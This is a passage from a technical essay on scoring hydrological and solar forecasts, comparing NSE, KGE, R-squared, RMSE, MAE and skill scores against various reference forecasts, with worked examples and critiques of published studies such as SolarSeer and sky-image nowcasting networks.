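Calibrating on KGE improves the correlation, the spread and the mean on all three rivers, yet NSE falls. On the Zaya, it falls because $r^2$ rises only from 0.510 to 0.537, while the penalty $(a-r)^2$ in the NSE formula rises from 0.025 to 0.086.

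KGE is not consistent for the mean, so a forecaster can raise it by exaggerating. An unbiased forecast with $r$ and $a$ both equal to 0.8 has a KGE of 0.72. Stretching every departure from the average by a quarter raises $a$ to 1 and KGE to 0.80, but it adds no information and increases the mean squared error by 11 percent.

KGE doesn't fix the underestimation of floods either, because even when the simulated flows have the right spread and no bias, both regression slopes equal $r$, which is still below 1. Gupta and colleagues say this is probably the score's most problematic characteristic. KGE also uses the mean and standard deviation of the whole record, so too much simulated water in spring can cancel too little in autumn.

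The NSE and KGE scales are also easy to confuse. For a forecast with the right mean and spread, KGE equals $r$ while NSE equals $2r-1$, so an NSE of 0.60 corresponds to a KGE of 0.80. A constant forecast at the observed mean has an NSE of zero but a KGE of $1-\sqrt{2}$, or −0.41, if its undefined correlation counts as zero. In Austria the median NSE was 0.76 after calibration on NSE and the median KGE was 0.86 after calibration on KGE, but this difference is not evidence that the models calibrated on KGE were better.

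Gupta and colleagues wrote that they used KGE only for illustration and were not trying to design an improved measure. It has still become one of the two most popular scores in the field.

### How much the season explains

NSE compares a model with a constant, and on a river fed by melting snow a constant is very easy to beat. In *Do Nash values have value?*, Schaefli and Gupta (2007) took three high Alpine rivers and replaced the model with the average flow for each calendar day. This forecast does not use the current year's weather. For rivers fed mainly by rain, they built another simple reference by scaling the rainfall to match the river's average flow, delaying it by a day or two, and smoothing it with a moving average.

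| River | Reference forecast | NSE of model | NSE of reference | Skill over reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhone | calendar-day average | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Lonza | calendar-day average | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Drance | calendar-day average | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Leaf River, 1948 | smoothed rainfall | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Leaf River, 1978 | smoothed rainfall | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Rietholzbach | smoothed rainfall | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.85 |

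The last column is the skill score for mean squared error, recalculated from the two columns before it. For the rain-fed rivers it matches the published values, apart from rounding. For the Alpine rivers Schaefli and Gupta print 0.55, 0.62 and 0.22, which are too low for rounding to explain, but the order of the rivers is the same.

In the lower half of the table, three results share an NSE of 0.87 but remove between 55 and 85 percent of the simple forecast's squared error. Leaf River, in Mississippi, appears twice with the same model, and NSE doesn't show that the model adds much less in 1978 than in 1948. In the upper half, the Drance model's 0.90 is less impressive than it sounds, because a forecast based only on the calendar date scores 0.84. An earlier study of high Alpine catchments had even passed 0.9 by trying random values for seven parameters.

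A much larger test appeared in April 2026. Ruzzante, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *High Nash–Sutcliffe Efficiencies conceal poor simulations of interannual variance in seasonal regimes*, examined published simulations from 18 regional and global models. Six were neural networks with a memory for past inputs, eleven simulated physical processes, and one was a hybrid. The team split each flow record into a seasonal part (the average for each calendar day), a year-to-year part (departures that vary slowly, such as an unusually wet summer) and an irregular remainder. The variances of these parts add up to the total, and so NSE is a weighted average:

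$$\text{NSE} = w_s\,\text{NSE}_s + w_y\,\text{NSE}_y + w_i\,\text{NSE}_i .$$

Each weight is that part's share of the observed variance. The seasonal share $w_s$ is also the NSE of the calendar-day average when that average is calculated and tested on the same data.

Two made-up rivers show how much the weights can affect NSE. On the first, the season accounts for 80 percent of the variance, and year-to-year changes and the remainder account for 10 percent each. A model that scores 0.98 on the season, 0.30 on year-to-year changes and 0.50 on the remainder has an NSE of 0.86. On the second river, the shares are 20, 20 and 60 percent, and the model scores 0.90, 0.60 and 0.70. Its score on year-to-year changes is twice as high as on the first river, but its NSE is only 0.72.

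Ruzzante and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They called a catchment highly seasonal if the season made up more than half of the variance. The models consistently had their highest NSE and KGE in these catchments, but they usually scored lower on the year-to-year part there than elsewhere. They also simulated year-to-year changes in 41 yearly statistics, such as the lowest weekly flow and the date of the annual peak, less accurately in the highly seasonal catchments. *Large-sample hydrologic models poorly simulate interannual variability in seasonal catchments*, a summary for a 2026 conference, singles out yearly extremes and monthly mean flows. Many of these catchments are in the Alps, the tropics and the polar regions, where planners most want to know how rivers will respond to a changing climate, and a model with a very high NSE there can still be of little help in predicting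 that response.

### A few flood days

Squared error gives most of its weight to the largest misses, and on a river those tend to fall on flood days. If a river alternates between 5 and 15 cubic metres per second on 1,000 days and floods at 210 on another five, those five days account for 88 percent of the variance in flow over all 1,005 days.

Model A is off by 2 on every ordinary day but forecasts only 130 for each flood. Model B forecasts 190 for each flood but 10 on every ordinary day, so it has no skill on ordinary days. B has the higher NSE (0.88 against 0.84), although A is much closer to the actual flow on 99.5 percent of days and has less than half of B's MAE (2.4 against 5.1).

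The ranking is also fragile, because B leads only if the record contains at least four floods. In a bootstrap, which draws days at random from the record with replacement and recalculates the score each time, about a quarter of the 1,005-day samples contain three floods or fewer, and A leads in those.

Martyn Clark and co-authors made this point about real rivers in a 2021 paper, *The abuse of popular performance metrics in hydrologic modeling*. They used the bootstrap to measure how far NSE and KGE depend on the particular days in the record, and found considerable uncertainty. Their code is now an R package, described in RDocumentation's *gumboot* (2025). It can run the analysis on all 671 catchments of CAMELS, a collection of American rivers with little human disturbance. The median catchment covers only 336 square kilometres, according to the documentation of the package's *CAMELS_bootjack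 function*. Resampling single days, as in the example above, will usually underestimate the uncertainty in real flow records because neighbouring days resemble each other, so it is safer to resample whole years.

Giving floods a large weight can still be reasonable, and a flood forecaster may well prefer model B. But a difference of 0.04 in NSE that depends on five days is weak evidence that B is better, even for forecasting floods.

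### Would RMSE and MAE be better?

In *Friends don't let friends use NSE or KGE for hydrologic model accuracy evaluation*, Williams (2025) recommended replacing both scores with RMSE and MAE, arguing that NSE and KGE mix up a model's accuracy with the variability of the flow. Clark, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on Williams (2025)*, share this concern but reject the replacement, because RMSE also mixes up the two when an analyst compares rivers.

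The arithmetic supports them. Suppose two rivers have standard deviations of 10 and 100 cubic metres per second, and a model reaches an NSE of 0.80 on both. Its RMSE is 4.5 on the first and 45 on the second, which makes it look ten times worse on the second river. On a single river, NSE and RMSE rank models identically, whereas MAE rewards forecasts of the median rather than the mean. Clark and colleagues add that NSE and KGE help different groups compare their models in standard test environments.

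Williams is right on one practical point, that a reservoir manager can see how large the forecast errors typically are from an RMSE in cubic metres per second but not from an NSE of 0.80.

### The claim that R-squared is more informative

The best-known recent defence of R-squared outside hydrology, *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE* (Chicco, Warrens and Jurman, 2021), proposes it as the standard score in every scientific field. Chicco and colleagues argue that an MAE or RMSE of 0.7 could come from an excellent model or a terrible one, since these scores have no upper limit. R-squared has a best value of 1, and a value of 0 means the model does no better than always predicting the mean.

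They therefore set MAE, MAPE, MSE and RMSE aside and compare R-squared only with SMAPE, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error. SMAPE divides each absolute error by the average size of the forecast and the observation, and runs from 0 to 2. They halve it and subtract the result from 1 to put it on a scale like that of R-squared.

In one of their examples, the true values are the numbers from 1 to 100, and a model gets 90 of them exactly right but predicts zero for the other ten. The rescaled SMAPE is 0.90 wherever the ten misses fall. R-squared is 0.995 if they are the ten smallest numbers, 0.629 if they are 51 to 60, and −0.096 if they are the ten largest. The example is a fair criticism of SMAPE, which gives the same penalty for predicting zero when the true value is 100 as when it is 1. It is not an argument against MAE, which rises from 0.55 to 5.55 and 9.55 in the same three cases.

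The example also undermines their claim that R-squared is high only if a model predicts most of the values correctly. A forecast that is 1 too high for all hundred numbers gets none of them right but has an R-squared of 0.999. The last of the three models gets 90 right, missing only the ten largest, which on a river would be the floods, and it scores below zero. R-squared depends on the total squared error relative to the spread, whether that error comes from ten values or all of them.

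Another example compares a sensible straight line with a tenth-degree polynomial that passes exactly through the first ten of twenty noisy points and then diverges sharply from the rest. With all twenty points, the polynomial's R-squared is about −46 billion, but its rescaled SMAPE is still 0.50, which hides how badly it fits. SMAPE is nearly as good as R-squared for choosing between the two models, however. The polynomial scores better on both metrics with the first ten points, the line scores better on both from twelve points on, and the two metrics give different rankings only at eleven.

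Chicco and colleagues also discuss a model that predicts 1 every time for seven observations, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3. They consider it clear that the model "performed poorly", and they count its R-squared of −0.35 as a success for the score. Yet 1 is the median, so no other constant has a lower MAE, and the prediction is exactly right five times out of seven. Predicting the mean, 1.43, is never right and gives a higher MAE (0.61 against 0.43), but it has a higher R-squared. In this small version of Gneiting's simulation, whether the model performed poorly depends entirely on whether the user wanted the mean.

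Chicco and colleagues also ran three methods on the medical records of 615 people, some of them with hepatitis, and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data. R-squared, MSE and RMSE ranked random forests first, linear regression second and a decision tree third. MAE put the tree second, and MAPE and SMAPE put it first. They take the agreement of three of the six scores as a sign that the R-squared ranking is the most informative. But they explain earlier in the paper that R-squared, MSE and RMSE must always rank models identically, so the three should count as one score. The R-squared ranking then has the support of one score, as does MAE's, while the ranking that MAPE and SMAPE share has the support of two. A second data set, on obesity, gives better support because every score except SMAPE produces the same order, though this is three separate scores against one, not five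 against one.

The rivers are the hardest test for the central claim that an R-squared such as 0.8 signals a very good model whatever the distribution of the data. On the Drance, a forecast based only on the calendar date has an R-squared of 0.84. A low value can also mislead, since Gneiting's statistician has an R-squared of 0.24 in a setting where nobody could forecast the mean better. R-squared does allow comparison across units, so it is unaffected if one clinic scores depression from 0 to 10 and another from 0 to 100. But it still depends on how varied the patients are and how much of that variation is easy to predict.

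The referees raised some of this before publication. PeerJ's *Review History* shows that one of the three called the work an "anecdotal evaluation" and objected that it was hard to say which score was better without a clear standard. Another was largely favourable but found the first version "quite one-sided", and asked for more real data and more discussion of R-squared's weaknesses. The obesity data satisfied that referee, who still hoped for a deeper discussion in future work. The referee who wanted a clear standard was not one of the two who reviewed the revision. Consistency would have provided that standard, under which R-squared is suitable for ranking forecasts of the mean on a single test set but wrong for forecasts of the median.

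## Day-ahead solar forecasts corrected for one score or another

Mean and median irradiance can be far apart even for a single hour. Suppose irradiance at 11 a.m. tomorrow will be 760 W/m² with probability 0.60 (clear sky), 450 W/m² with probability 0.25 (broken cloud) and 150 W/m² with probability 0.15 (thick cloud). The median is 760 W/m² and the mean is 591 W/m².

| Forecast (W/m²) | Bias | MAE | RMSE | MAPE | R-squared | Explained variance |
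|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760, the median | +169 | 169 | 283 | 78% | −0.56 | 0 |
| 591, the mean | 0 | 203 | 226 | 65% | 0 | 0 |
| 450 | −141 | 231 | 267 | 54% | −0.39 | 0 |

Each forecast does best on one of the three error scores, for the reasons given with Gneiting's simulation. If the forecaster issued the same one on many such days, its explained variance would be zero, because a constant forecast explains no variance.

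The three forecasts contain the same amount of information about the weather. If one company issued the median and another, with identical information, issued the mean, the first would have a 17 percent lower MAE and the second a 20 percent lower RMSE, so each could claim to be the better forecaster.

Gneiting, Lerch and Schulz (2023), in *Probabilistic solar forecasting*, used data from 2017 to 2019 to estimate distributions of this kind for hourly irradiance at Bondville, Illinois. The quantiles of those distributions also cluster near the top.

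### Correcting a weather model

Day-ahead solar forecasts usually start from numerical weather prediction (NWP), which simulates the physics of the atmosphere. The simulated irradiance is often systematically wrong at a particular site, so forecasters correct it using past observations. They have to decide what the correction should achieve, such as the lowest squared or absolute error. Mayer and Yang (2023), in *Calibration of deterministic NWP forecasts and its impact on verification*, call this choice the directive and use a solar case study to examine how it affects different aspects of forecast quality.

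The simplest correction is linear: multiply every forecast by one constant and add another. Suppose observed irradiance at a site has a standard deviation of 250 W/m². The raw forecasts have a standard deviation of 270, are 40 too high on average, and have a correlation of 0.85 with the observations. Three linear corrections then give these results:

| Correction | Bias | Standard deviation | RMSE | Correlation |
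|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +40 | 270 | 149 | 0.85 |
| Subtract the bias | 0 | 270 | 144 | 0.85 |
| Match the observed mean and spread | 0 | 250 | 137 | 0.85 |
| Minimise squared error | 0 | 213 | 132 | 0.85 |

The last correction gives the lowest RMSE, but its forecasts vary 15 percent less than the observations. River modellers face the same trade-off. A linear correction that minimises MAE would also keep the correlation at 0.85, but it would usually leave some bias on skewed data.

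Mayer and Yang argue that correlation is therefore the best measure of an NWP model's potential performance when users will apply a linear correction. They give three reasons: the directive doesn't change the correlation, the correlation is enough to calculate the skill of the corrected forecasts, and ranking by correlation avoids a possible weakness of squared error. As in the section on river flow, R-squared equals the squared correlation, $r^2$, once the correction has minimised squared error. RMSE is then below that of a constant forecast at the mean by

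$$1-\sqrt{1-r^2},$$

or 47 percent in the example.

This matters most when an analyst compares uncorrected models. Suppose a rival model has a correlation of only 0.82 but no bias and the spread that minimises its squared error. Its RMSE is 143, lower than the first model's uncorrected 149. A linear correction reduces the first model's RMSE to 132 but can't improve the rival's. Comparing the uncorrected RMSEs would therefore lead a user who plans to correct the forecasts to choose the wrong model.

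Correlation ignores errors in irradiance forecasts that users can't correct without past observations, for example at a new plant. The daily cycle also raises correlation, just as it raises R-squared. In the half-sine model used for the Korean stations, a forecast based only on the time of day has a correlation of 0.89 when cloudiness varies by 40 percent of its mean.

In *Verifying operational intra-day solar forecasts from ECMWF and NOAA*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that correcting the forecasts of three operational models did not make up for the weaker models' shortcomings. They compared forecasts 1 to 12 hours ahead at seven sites throughout 2020, using HRES from the European weather centre ECMWF, and HRRR and RAP from the American agency NOAA. They applied three linear corrections, each optimal in a different respect.

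The raw HRES forecasts had an RMSE of 14.0 to 33.7 percent, against 19.0 to 53.2 percent for HRRR and 19.2 to 45.9 percent for RAP. The American models had large biases, but even after correction they did worse than uncorrected HRES, so correctable bias explains only part of the gap.

### Leaving out the night

Including night hours changes skill scores much less than it changes RMSE and R-squared. If the model and the reference forecast are both correct at night, adding those hours multiplies both mean squared errors by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio.

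Results from the solar array in Southampton confirm this. In the time-ordered test by Dehghan and colleagues, the ensemble's RMSE is 2.7 percent lower than the main reference forecast's with the night included and 2.9 percent lower in daylight alone. On random days, it is 31.0 and 31.2 percent lower, respectively.

MAE is more sensitive here because small errors count for more when they aren't squared. In daylight the ensemble has the lower MAE, 199 watts against 203 for the reference. Over all hours the reference has the lower total absolute error, 0.440 watt-hours for each watt-hour generated, against 0.448 for the ensemble. The published figures imply that when the sun was below 5 degrees or had set, the ensemble was wrong by about 7 watts on average and the reference by about 2. That difference of about 5 watts reverses the ranking, though it wouldn't matter to anyone running the site.

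Hours when the sun is low cause a different problem for skill scores. *Comparison of statistical post-processing methods for probabilistic NWP forecasts of solar radiation* (2019) tested several ways of correcting a weather model's solar forecasts and reports RMSE reductions of 2 to 3 percent in winter and 7.5 to 10 percent in summer and autumn. Skill fell in the hours closest to night because the forecasts and the long-run average both approach zero then. Averaging hourly skill scores would give those hours as much weight as noon. Adding up the squared errors across hours before taking the ratio avoids this, since low-sun hours contribute little to either total.

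### Scoring the clear-sky index

The forecast evaluation platform documented in Solar Forecast Arbiter's *Metrics* divides errors in power by the solar plant's fixed capacity but does not normalise errors in irradiance. For irradiance, the closest equivalent to capacity is the irradiance $G_t$ that a cloudless sky would give at time $t$, so an analyst can score forecasts of the clear-sky index, $k_t=y_t/G_t$.

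Unlike the division in MAPE, dividing by $G_t$ doesn't change which forecast is best, because $G_t$ is known in advance and scales every possible outcome by the same amount. If the cloudless value in the opening example is 760 W/m², the three outcomes become 1.00, 0.59 and 0.20. The median index of 1.00 still has the lowest MAE, and the mean index of 0.78 still has the lowest RMSE. They correspond to the same forecasts as before, 760 and 591 W/m².

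Scoring the index also removes the part of the score that comes from the time of day alone. In the half-sine model, the forecast based only on the time of day has an R-squared of 0.79 for irradiance but zero for the index, because it predicts the same index every hour.

The disadvantage is that dividing by $G_t$ changes how much each hour counts. The squared error of the index is the squared error of irradiance divided by $G_t^2$, so an error of 10 W/m² counts 400 times as much when the cloudless value is 40 as when it is 800. This can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose the cloudless value is 100 in the early morning and 800 at noon:

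| Model | Morning error (W/m²) | Noon error (W/m²) | RMSE, irradiance | RMSE, index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 80 | 56.7 | 0.08 |
| Y | 30 | 40 | 35.4 | 0.22 |

Model X scores much better on the index, even though Y is much better for anyone who needs to know how much energy will arrive. Analysts who score the index therefore need to exclude low-sun hours, and the ranking can depend on the cutoff they choose.

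Ratios of this kind can also be extreme. Dehghan and colleagues trained one of their models on the array's output divided by the output expected from a weather product's irradiance. The ratio exceeded 1.5 in 10.3 percent of daylight observations and reached 21.7, mostly when the weather product showed heavy cloud over a site that was generating power. They capped it at 1.5 for training. Clear-sky irradiance is a steadier denominator because it doesn't depend on a cloud estimate. But it comes from a model, and any error in the model's haze estimate affects the index.

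### Skill against which reference?

The usual skill score in solar forecasting is

$$s = 1-\frac{\text{RMSE}_{\text{forecast}}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{reference}}}.$$

A skill score based on RMSE gives smaller numbers than the skill scores for squared error in the sections on traffic and rivers. A 30 percent reduction in RMSE is a 51 percent reduction in mean squared error.

*Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026), a recent review, describes three simple references. Persistence repeats the value from the same time on the previous day. Smart persistence repeats an earlier clear-sky index and multiplies it by the new cloudless value:

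$$f_t = k_{t-h}\,G_t .$$

Climatology is the average for the same month and hour. The review uses $h=48$ hours for day-ahead forecasts because $h=24$ would require observations that often don't exist yet when the forecast is issued.

Other papers use the same names for different reference forecasts. *A Meta-Analysis of Solar Forecasting Based on Skill Score* (Nguyen and Müsgens, 2022) defines climatology as one constant, the average of the whole sample. Skill against that constant is R-squared on another scale, $1-\sqrt{1-R^2}$. The best Korean forecasts for the next 24 hours, with an R-squared of 0.84, therefore have a skill of 60 percent. Their skill is only about 22 percent against the average for each month and hour, which is also called climatology and had an estimated R-squared of 0.74.

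*Standard of reference in operational day-ahead deterministic solar forecasting* (2019), by Dazhi Yang, studies a year of hourly forecasts at 32 sites around the world. It argues for using the most accurate naive forecast as the reference, to avoid exaggerating skill, and recommends a weighted mixture of climatology and persistence. AIP Publishing (2019) presented the proposal as a response to the lack of a common procedure for checking solar forecasts. *Verification of deterministic solar forecasts* (2020), by Yang, Alessandrini and colleagues (33 authors in all), makes the same recommendation and says that it allows comparisons between models, places and periods "with appropriate caveats".

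The mixture's advantage follows from some short algebra. Let the clear-sky index have mean $\bar{k}$ and variance $\sigma^2$, both the same from day to day, and let $\gamma$ be the correlation between the index now and the index $h$ hours earlier. A mixture that gives weight $\alpha$ to the earlier index and $1-\alpha$ to the mean has a mean squared error of $\sigma^2(1+\alpha^2-2\alpha\gamma)$. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives climatology, setting it to 1 gives persistence, and the error is lowest when $\alpha=\gamma$:

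$$\text{climatology: } \sigma^2 \qquad \text{persistence: } 2(1-\gamma)\sigma^2 \qquad \text{best mixture: } (1-\gamma^2)\sigma^2 .$$

Persistence beats climatology only if the correlation $\gamma$ is above 0.5, and the best mixture of the two is never worse than either. *Making reference solar forecasts with climatology, persistence, and their optimal convex combination* (2019) likewise identifies $\gamma$ as the main guide to choosing a reference.

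If a forecast of the index has a correlation of 0.7 with the observations and the spread that minimises squared error, its RMSE is 0.714σ. The RMSE is the same in all three rows below, but the skill depends on the reference forecast and on how similar successive days are.

| Correlation with the earlier index, $\gamma$ | Skill against persistence | Skill against climatology | Skill against best mixture |
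|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 44% | 29% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 29% | 18% |
| 0.8 | −13% | 29% | −19% |

A paper can report high skill for an ordinary forecast if it uses a reference forecast that is easy to beat, such as persistence where the weather changes quickly or climatology where the weather is steady.

### One forecast, four skill scores

The Southampton study includes all of these references. The ensemble's daylight RMSE is 12.42 percent of capacity on randomly chosen days and 18.09 percent in the time-ordered test. The skill scores below are calculated from the published RMSEs.

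| Reference | RMSE, random days | Skill | RMSE, time order | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart persistence | 18.07% | 31% | 18.63% | 3% |
| Mixture of climatology and persistence | 18.18% | 32% | 22.28% | 19% |
| Climatology | 18.64% | 33% | 27.05% | 33% |
| Persistence | 22.89% | 46% | 24.92% | 27% |

In the time-ordered test, the skill of the same forecasts ranges from 3 to 33 percent. Climatology does badly there partly because data were scarce. For 54 percent of the daylight hours, the training period did not yet include the month in question, so Dehghan and colleagues had to use the average for that hour from other months. A skill of 33 percent against such a weak reference is little evidence of the ensemble's quality.

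The algebra fits these results well. On random days, the RMSEs of persistence and climatology imply a $\gamma$ of 0.25, from which the formula predicts 18.07 percent for the mixture; the actual figure is 18.18 percent. In the time-ordered test, the formula predicts 22.1 percent and the actual figure is 22.3 percent.

Smart persistence is the strongest reference partly because Dehghan and colleagues gave it extra information. Their version rescales yesterday's output using a weather product's irradiance for the target day, not just the cloudless value. In the main test, that product describes the weather after the fact. This makes the reference harder to beat than smart persistence in most other studies, so the 3 percent is not comparable with those studies' figures.

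A model's skill can also rise when its forecasts get worse. When the team replaced the after-the-fact weather with values predicted 24 hours earlier, the ensemble's RMSE in the time-ordered test rose from 18.09 to 18.93 percent. The reference's RMSE rose more, from 18.63 to 20.38 percent, so the ensemble's skill rose from 3 to 7 percent. On random days, the change made climatology the most accurate of the three simple references. The ensemble's skill was then 33 percent against smart persistence but only 25 percent against climatology.

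### Skill scores in the literature

Inconsistent definitions make it hard to combine results from different papers. Nguyen and Müsgens screened 1,447 papers and read 320 in full. Of those 320, they excluded 96 that did not report an RMSE skill score against persistence, smart persistence or a mixture, 22 with missing or unclear essential details, and 14 with forecasts at too coarse a time resolution. The remaining 188 papers supplied 4,687 skill scores.

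Their main finding is that the forecast horizon influences skill more than any other factor, so they advise analysing each horizon separately. They also found that skill has improved substantially over the years, though less for day-ahead forecasts than for shorter horizons. Their statistical model includes the type of reference as a factor, which is essential when the scores mix several types, but it can't fully correct for differences within a type, such as the extra weather information in Southampton's smart persistence.

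Calculating skill from MAE creates a further problem. In the opening example, suppose the reference is the average irradiance for that month and hour, 591. A forecaster who knows nothing more about the day but issues the median, 760, has a skill of 17 percent with MAE and −25 percent with RMSE. The reference for MAE should therefore be a median.

The benchmark of Gneiting and colleagues turns clear-sky irradiance into a full predictive distribution using only past data from the site. An analyst can then take the distribution's mean for RMSE or its median for MAE. The benchmark requires no tuning, so researchers have less opportunity to choose a weak version of it.

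### How SolarSeer is scored

SolarSeer, developed mainly at Microsoft, forecasts irradiance over most of the continental United States for the next 24 hours on a grid of about 5 kilometres. One neural network predicts cloud cover from the last six hours of satellite images, and another combines that prediction with clear-sky irradiance. SolarSeer produces a forecast in less than three seconds, over 1,500 times faster than HRRR, the NOAA model it is meant to outperform.

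*SolarSeer* evaluates the system on all of 2023 using RMSE and MAE. It compares the forecasts with ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, and with measurements from 1,800 weather stations. It also scores the change in irradiance from one hour to the next.

| Quantity and source of observations | RMSE compared with HRRR | MAE compared with HRRR |
|---|---|---|
| Irradiance, ERA5 | −27.3% | −36.1% |
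| Irradiance, stations | −15.4% | −16.9% |
| Hourly change, ERA5 | −50.1% | −49.0% |
| Hourly change, stations | −16.9% | −20.5% |

The station results are better evidence than the ERA5 results. SolarSeer learned from ERA5 data for earlier years, so it could also learn how ERA5 differs from real sunlight, while HRRR could not. ERA5 also has a much coarser grid than HRRR, about 25 kilometres against 3, so it lacks the small clouds that HRRR simulates. SolarSeer's advantage in hourly changes is two thirds smaller against station measurements than against ERA5. It still has a lower RMSE than HRRR at 1,778 of the 1,800 stations, even though its training included no station data.

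These percentages are equivalent to skill scores with HRRR as the reference. If both systems correctly forecast zero at night, including the night would not change the percentages. A more serious concern is that HRRR may be too weak a reference. At the stations, its RMSE and MAE are only slightly lower than those of clear-sky irradiance, a forecast that assumes there is never any cloud. SolarSeer's RMSE is therefore only a little more than 15 percent below that of a forecast that uses no weather information.

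Climatology might achieve as much. In the opening example, forecasting the average of 591 instead of the cloudless value of 760 lowers RMSE by 20 percent without any knowledge of the day's weather. The reduction at American stations would depend on how cloudy they are, but *SolarSeer* includes no comparison with climatology, persistence or a mixture of the two.

Bias could explain part of the advantage too, since Yang and colleagues found large biases in HRRR at their seven sites. Removing a constant bias equal to 53 percent of HRRR's RMSE would lower that RMSE by 15.4 percent. The results for hourly changes are some evidence against this explanation, because a constant bias cancels when one hour is subtracted from the next. But the bias of a model with too little cloud grows and shrinks with the sun, so it would not cancel completely. A comparison with linearly corrected HRRR forecasts,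 or a table of biases, would show whether bias explains part of the advantage.

Hedging is another possible explanation for SolarSeer's advantage. HRRR tends to predict cloud cover near 0 or 100 percent, while SolarSeer also predicts values in between, which *SolarSeer* counts as an improvement because such values occur in the observations. Like the forecast of 591, intermediate forecasts also lower RMSE when the forecaster doesn't know whether it will be cloudy. But hedging is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because hedging toward the mean would usually help RMSE more than MAE, and SolarSeer's advantage is larger on MAE in three of the four comparisons.

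*SolarSeer* calls HRRR the state of the art for the continental United States, but the European model HRES may be a stronger rival. At the seven sites, the lowest RMSE of the raw HRES forecasts was 26 percent below the lowest for HRRR, and the highest was 37 percent below the highest for HRRR. Those forecasts covered different places, a different year and only the first 12 hours, so this doesn't prove that HRES would beat SolarSeer, but HRES is the obvious model to compare it with next.

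*SolarSeer* also presents the system as suitable for day-ahead electricity markets, where about 80 percent of electricity trading takes place. Its station scores are for forecasts that start at 06:00 UTC, around midnight in the central United States, and cover the day that is just starting. American day-ahead markets generally close the morning before. A 24-hour forecast issued before that deadline would end the next morning, before most of the sunlight the bids cover.

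## Irradiance minutes ahead from sky images

A day-ahead forecaster who doesn't know whether 11 a.m. will be clear or cloudy can reasonably predict an irradiance between the two. A forecaster working ten minutes ahead should do better, because the cloud that will cover the sun is often already in view. Researchers therefore train models on fisheye photographs of the whole sky. A few minutes' warning could give a plant operator time to start a backup generator or prepare a battery.

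In *Benchmarking of Deep Learning Irradiance Forecasting Models from Sky Images*, Paletta, Arbod and Lasenby (2021) tested four neural networks at SIRTA, an atmospheric observatory near Paris. Every two minutes, a camera there took a short exposure to show the area around the sun and a long one to show the rest of the sky. The networks forecast irradiance ten minutes ahead from the last eight minutes of photographs, recent irradiance and the sun's position. Paletta and colleagues trained them on 35,000 samples from 2017, tuned them on 2018 and tested them on 10,000 samples from 2019. The simplest network, a CNN, detects patterns in images. The other three (LSTM, 3D-CNN and ConvLSTM) also model how the images change over time.

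The team trained each network twice, once to minimise absolute error and once to minimise squared error. All eight versions have an RMSE 17.6 to 20.4 percent lower than smart persistence, which repeats the current clear-sky index. Their MAE is at most 10.4 percent lower, and the CNN trained on squared error has an MAE 3.7 percent higher than smart persistence. The CNN's RMSE skill is 18.1 percent whichever error it was trained on, so training it on squared error worsened its MAE without improving its RMSE.

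The forecast curves look much less impressive than the RMSE skill. On one July morning, all four networks forecast a peak between 9:30 and 9:35, ten minutes late and at the same time as persistence. When clouds passed quickly, the networks forecast values between the highs and lows. They underestimated every observation above 1,000 W/m², and three of them never forecast more than 900 W/m². Paletta and colleagues conclude that the networks behave like a "very smart persistence model", which avoids the largest errors but often misses the events the camera was meant to help predict.

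### A cloud forecast two minutes early

A small example shows how an averaged error can favour such forecasts. Suppose irradiance is 800 W/m² in nine of ten readings taken two minutes apart. In the sixth reading, a small cloud covers the sun and irradiance falls to 200 W/m². An operator starts a backup generator whenever the forecast falls below 400 W/m².

| Forecast | MAE | RMSE | Warns before the cloud arrives? |
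|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line at 800 | 60 | 190 | no |
| Drop to 200, two minutes early | 120 | 268 | yes |
| Drop to 200, two minutes late | 120 | 268 | no |
| Drop to 500 in the fifth and sixth readings | 60 | 134 | no |

The early forecast gets the depth and duration of the drop right, but it is wrong by 600 twice. In the fifth reading it predicts the drop too soon, and in the sixth, when the drop comes, it is already back at 800. The flat line is wrong by 600 only once, so it has half the MAE and a 29 percent lower RMSE, although it predicts no cloud. The late forecast is what persistence would give two minutes ahead, and it scores the same as the early one. The shallow drop has the lowest RMSE of the four but never triggers the generator.

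The double penalty depends on how long the cloud stays. If a forecast is early by $s$ minutes and the cloud lasts at least that long, the forecast is wrong for $2s$ minutes, while the flat line is wrong for as long as the cloud lasts. A forecast two minutes early is wrong for longer than the flat line only when the cloud lasts less than four minutes. If the sun stays covered, the early forecast is wrong only for the first two minutes.

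Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, describe it for storms that a model puts slightly in the wrong place. They found that AI weather models learn to smooth small features faster than they learn to predict them, which is consistent with how squared error favors too little spread in river models. They changed the part of squared error that comes from imperfect correlation so that making forecasts vary less than the observations no longer reduces it. They then applied the new formula separately at each spatial scale. Retraining GraphCast this way reduced the size of the smallest features it represented realistically from 1,250 km to 160 km.

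Restoring the forecasts' full spread without improving their correlation $r$ with the observations raises RMSE by a factor of $\sqrt{2/(1+r)}$ compared with the best amount of smoothing. The increase is 5 percent at a correlation of 0.8 and 15 percent at 0.5.

### Scoring slopes and delays

Paletta and colleagues added several measures intended to reveal missed or late changes. One of these, the ramp score, concerns rapid rises or falls in irradiance, called ramps. An algorithm divides the forecast and observed curves into straight segments, and the score is the average absolute difference between their slopes.

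Timing needs a different measure, which can be very simple for daily peaks in electricity demand. A forecasting competition described in *Electricity Load and Peak Forecasting* (2023) counted the hours between the forecast and actual peaks, so a peak forecast for 8 p.m. that came at 6 p.m. had an error of two hours. The final round scored the size of the peak and the shape of the curve around it separately.

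Clouds produce many peaks a day, so measuring timing errors requires matching forecast peaks to observed ones. The temporal distortion index (TDI) does this by stretching and squeezing the forecast's time axis until the two curves fit as well as possible, then expresses the amount of stretching as a percentage of the maximum. The temporal distortion mix (TDM) is 1 if all the stretching corrects lateness and −1 if it all corrects earliness. The last column below combines the two to estimate how much of the TDI comes from lateness.

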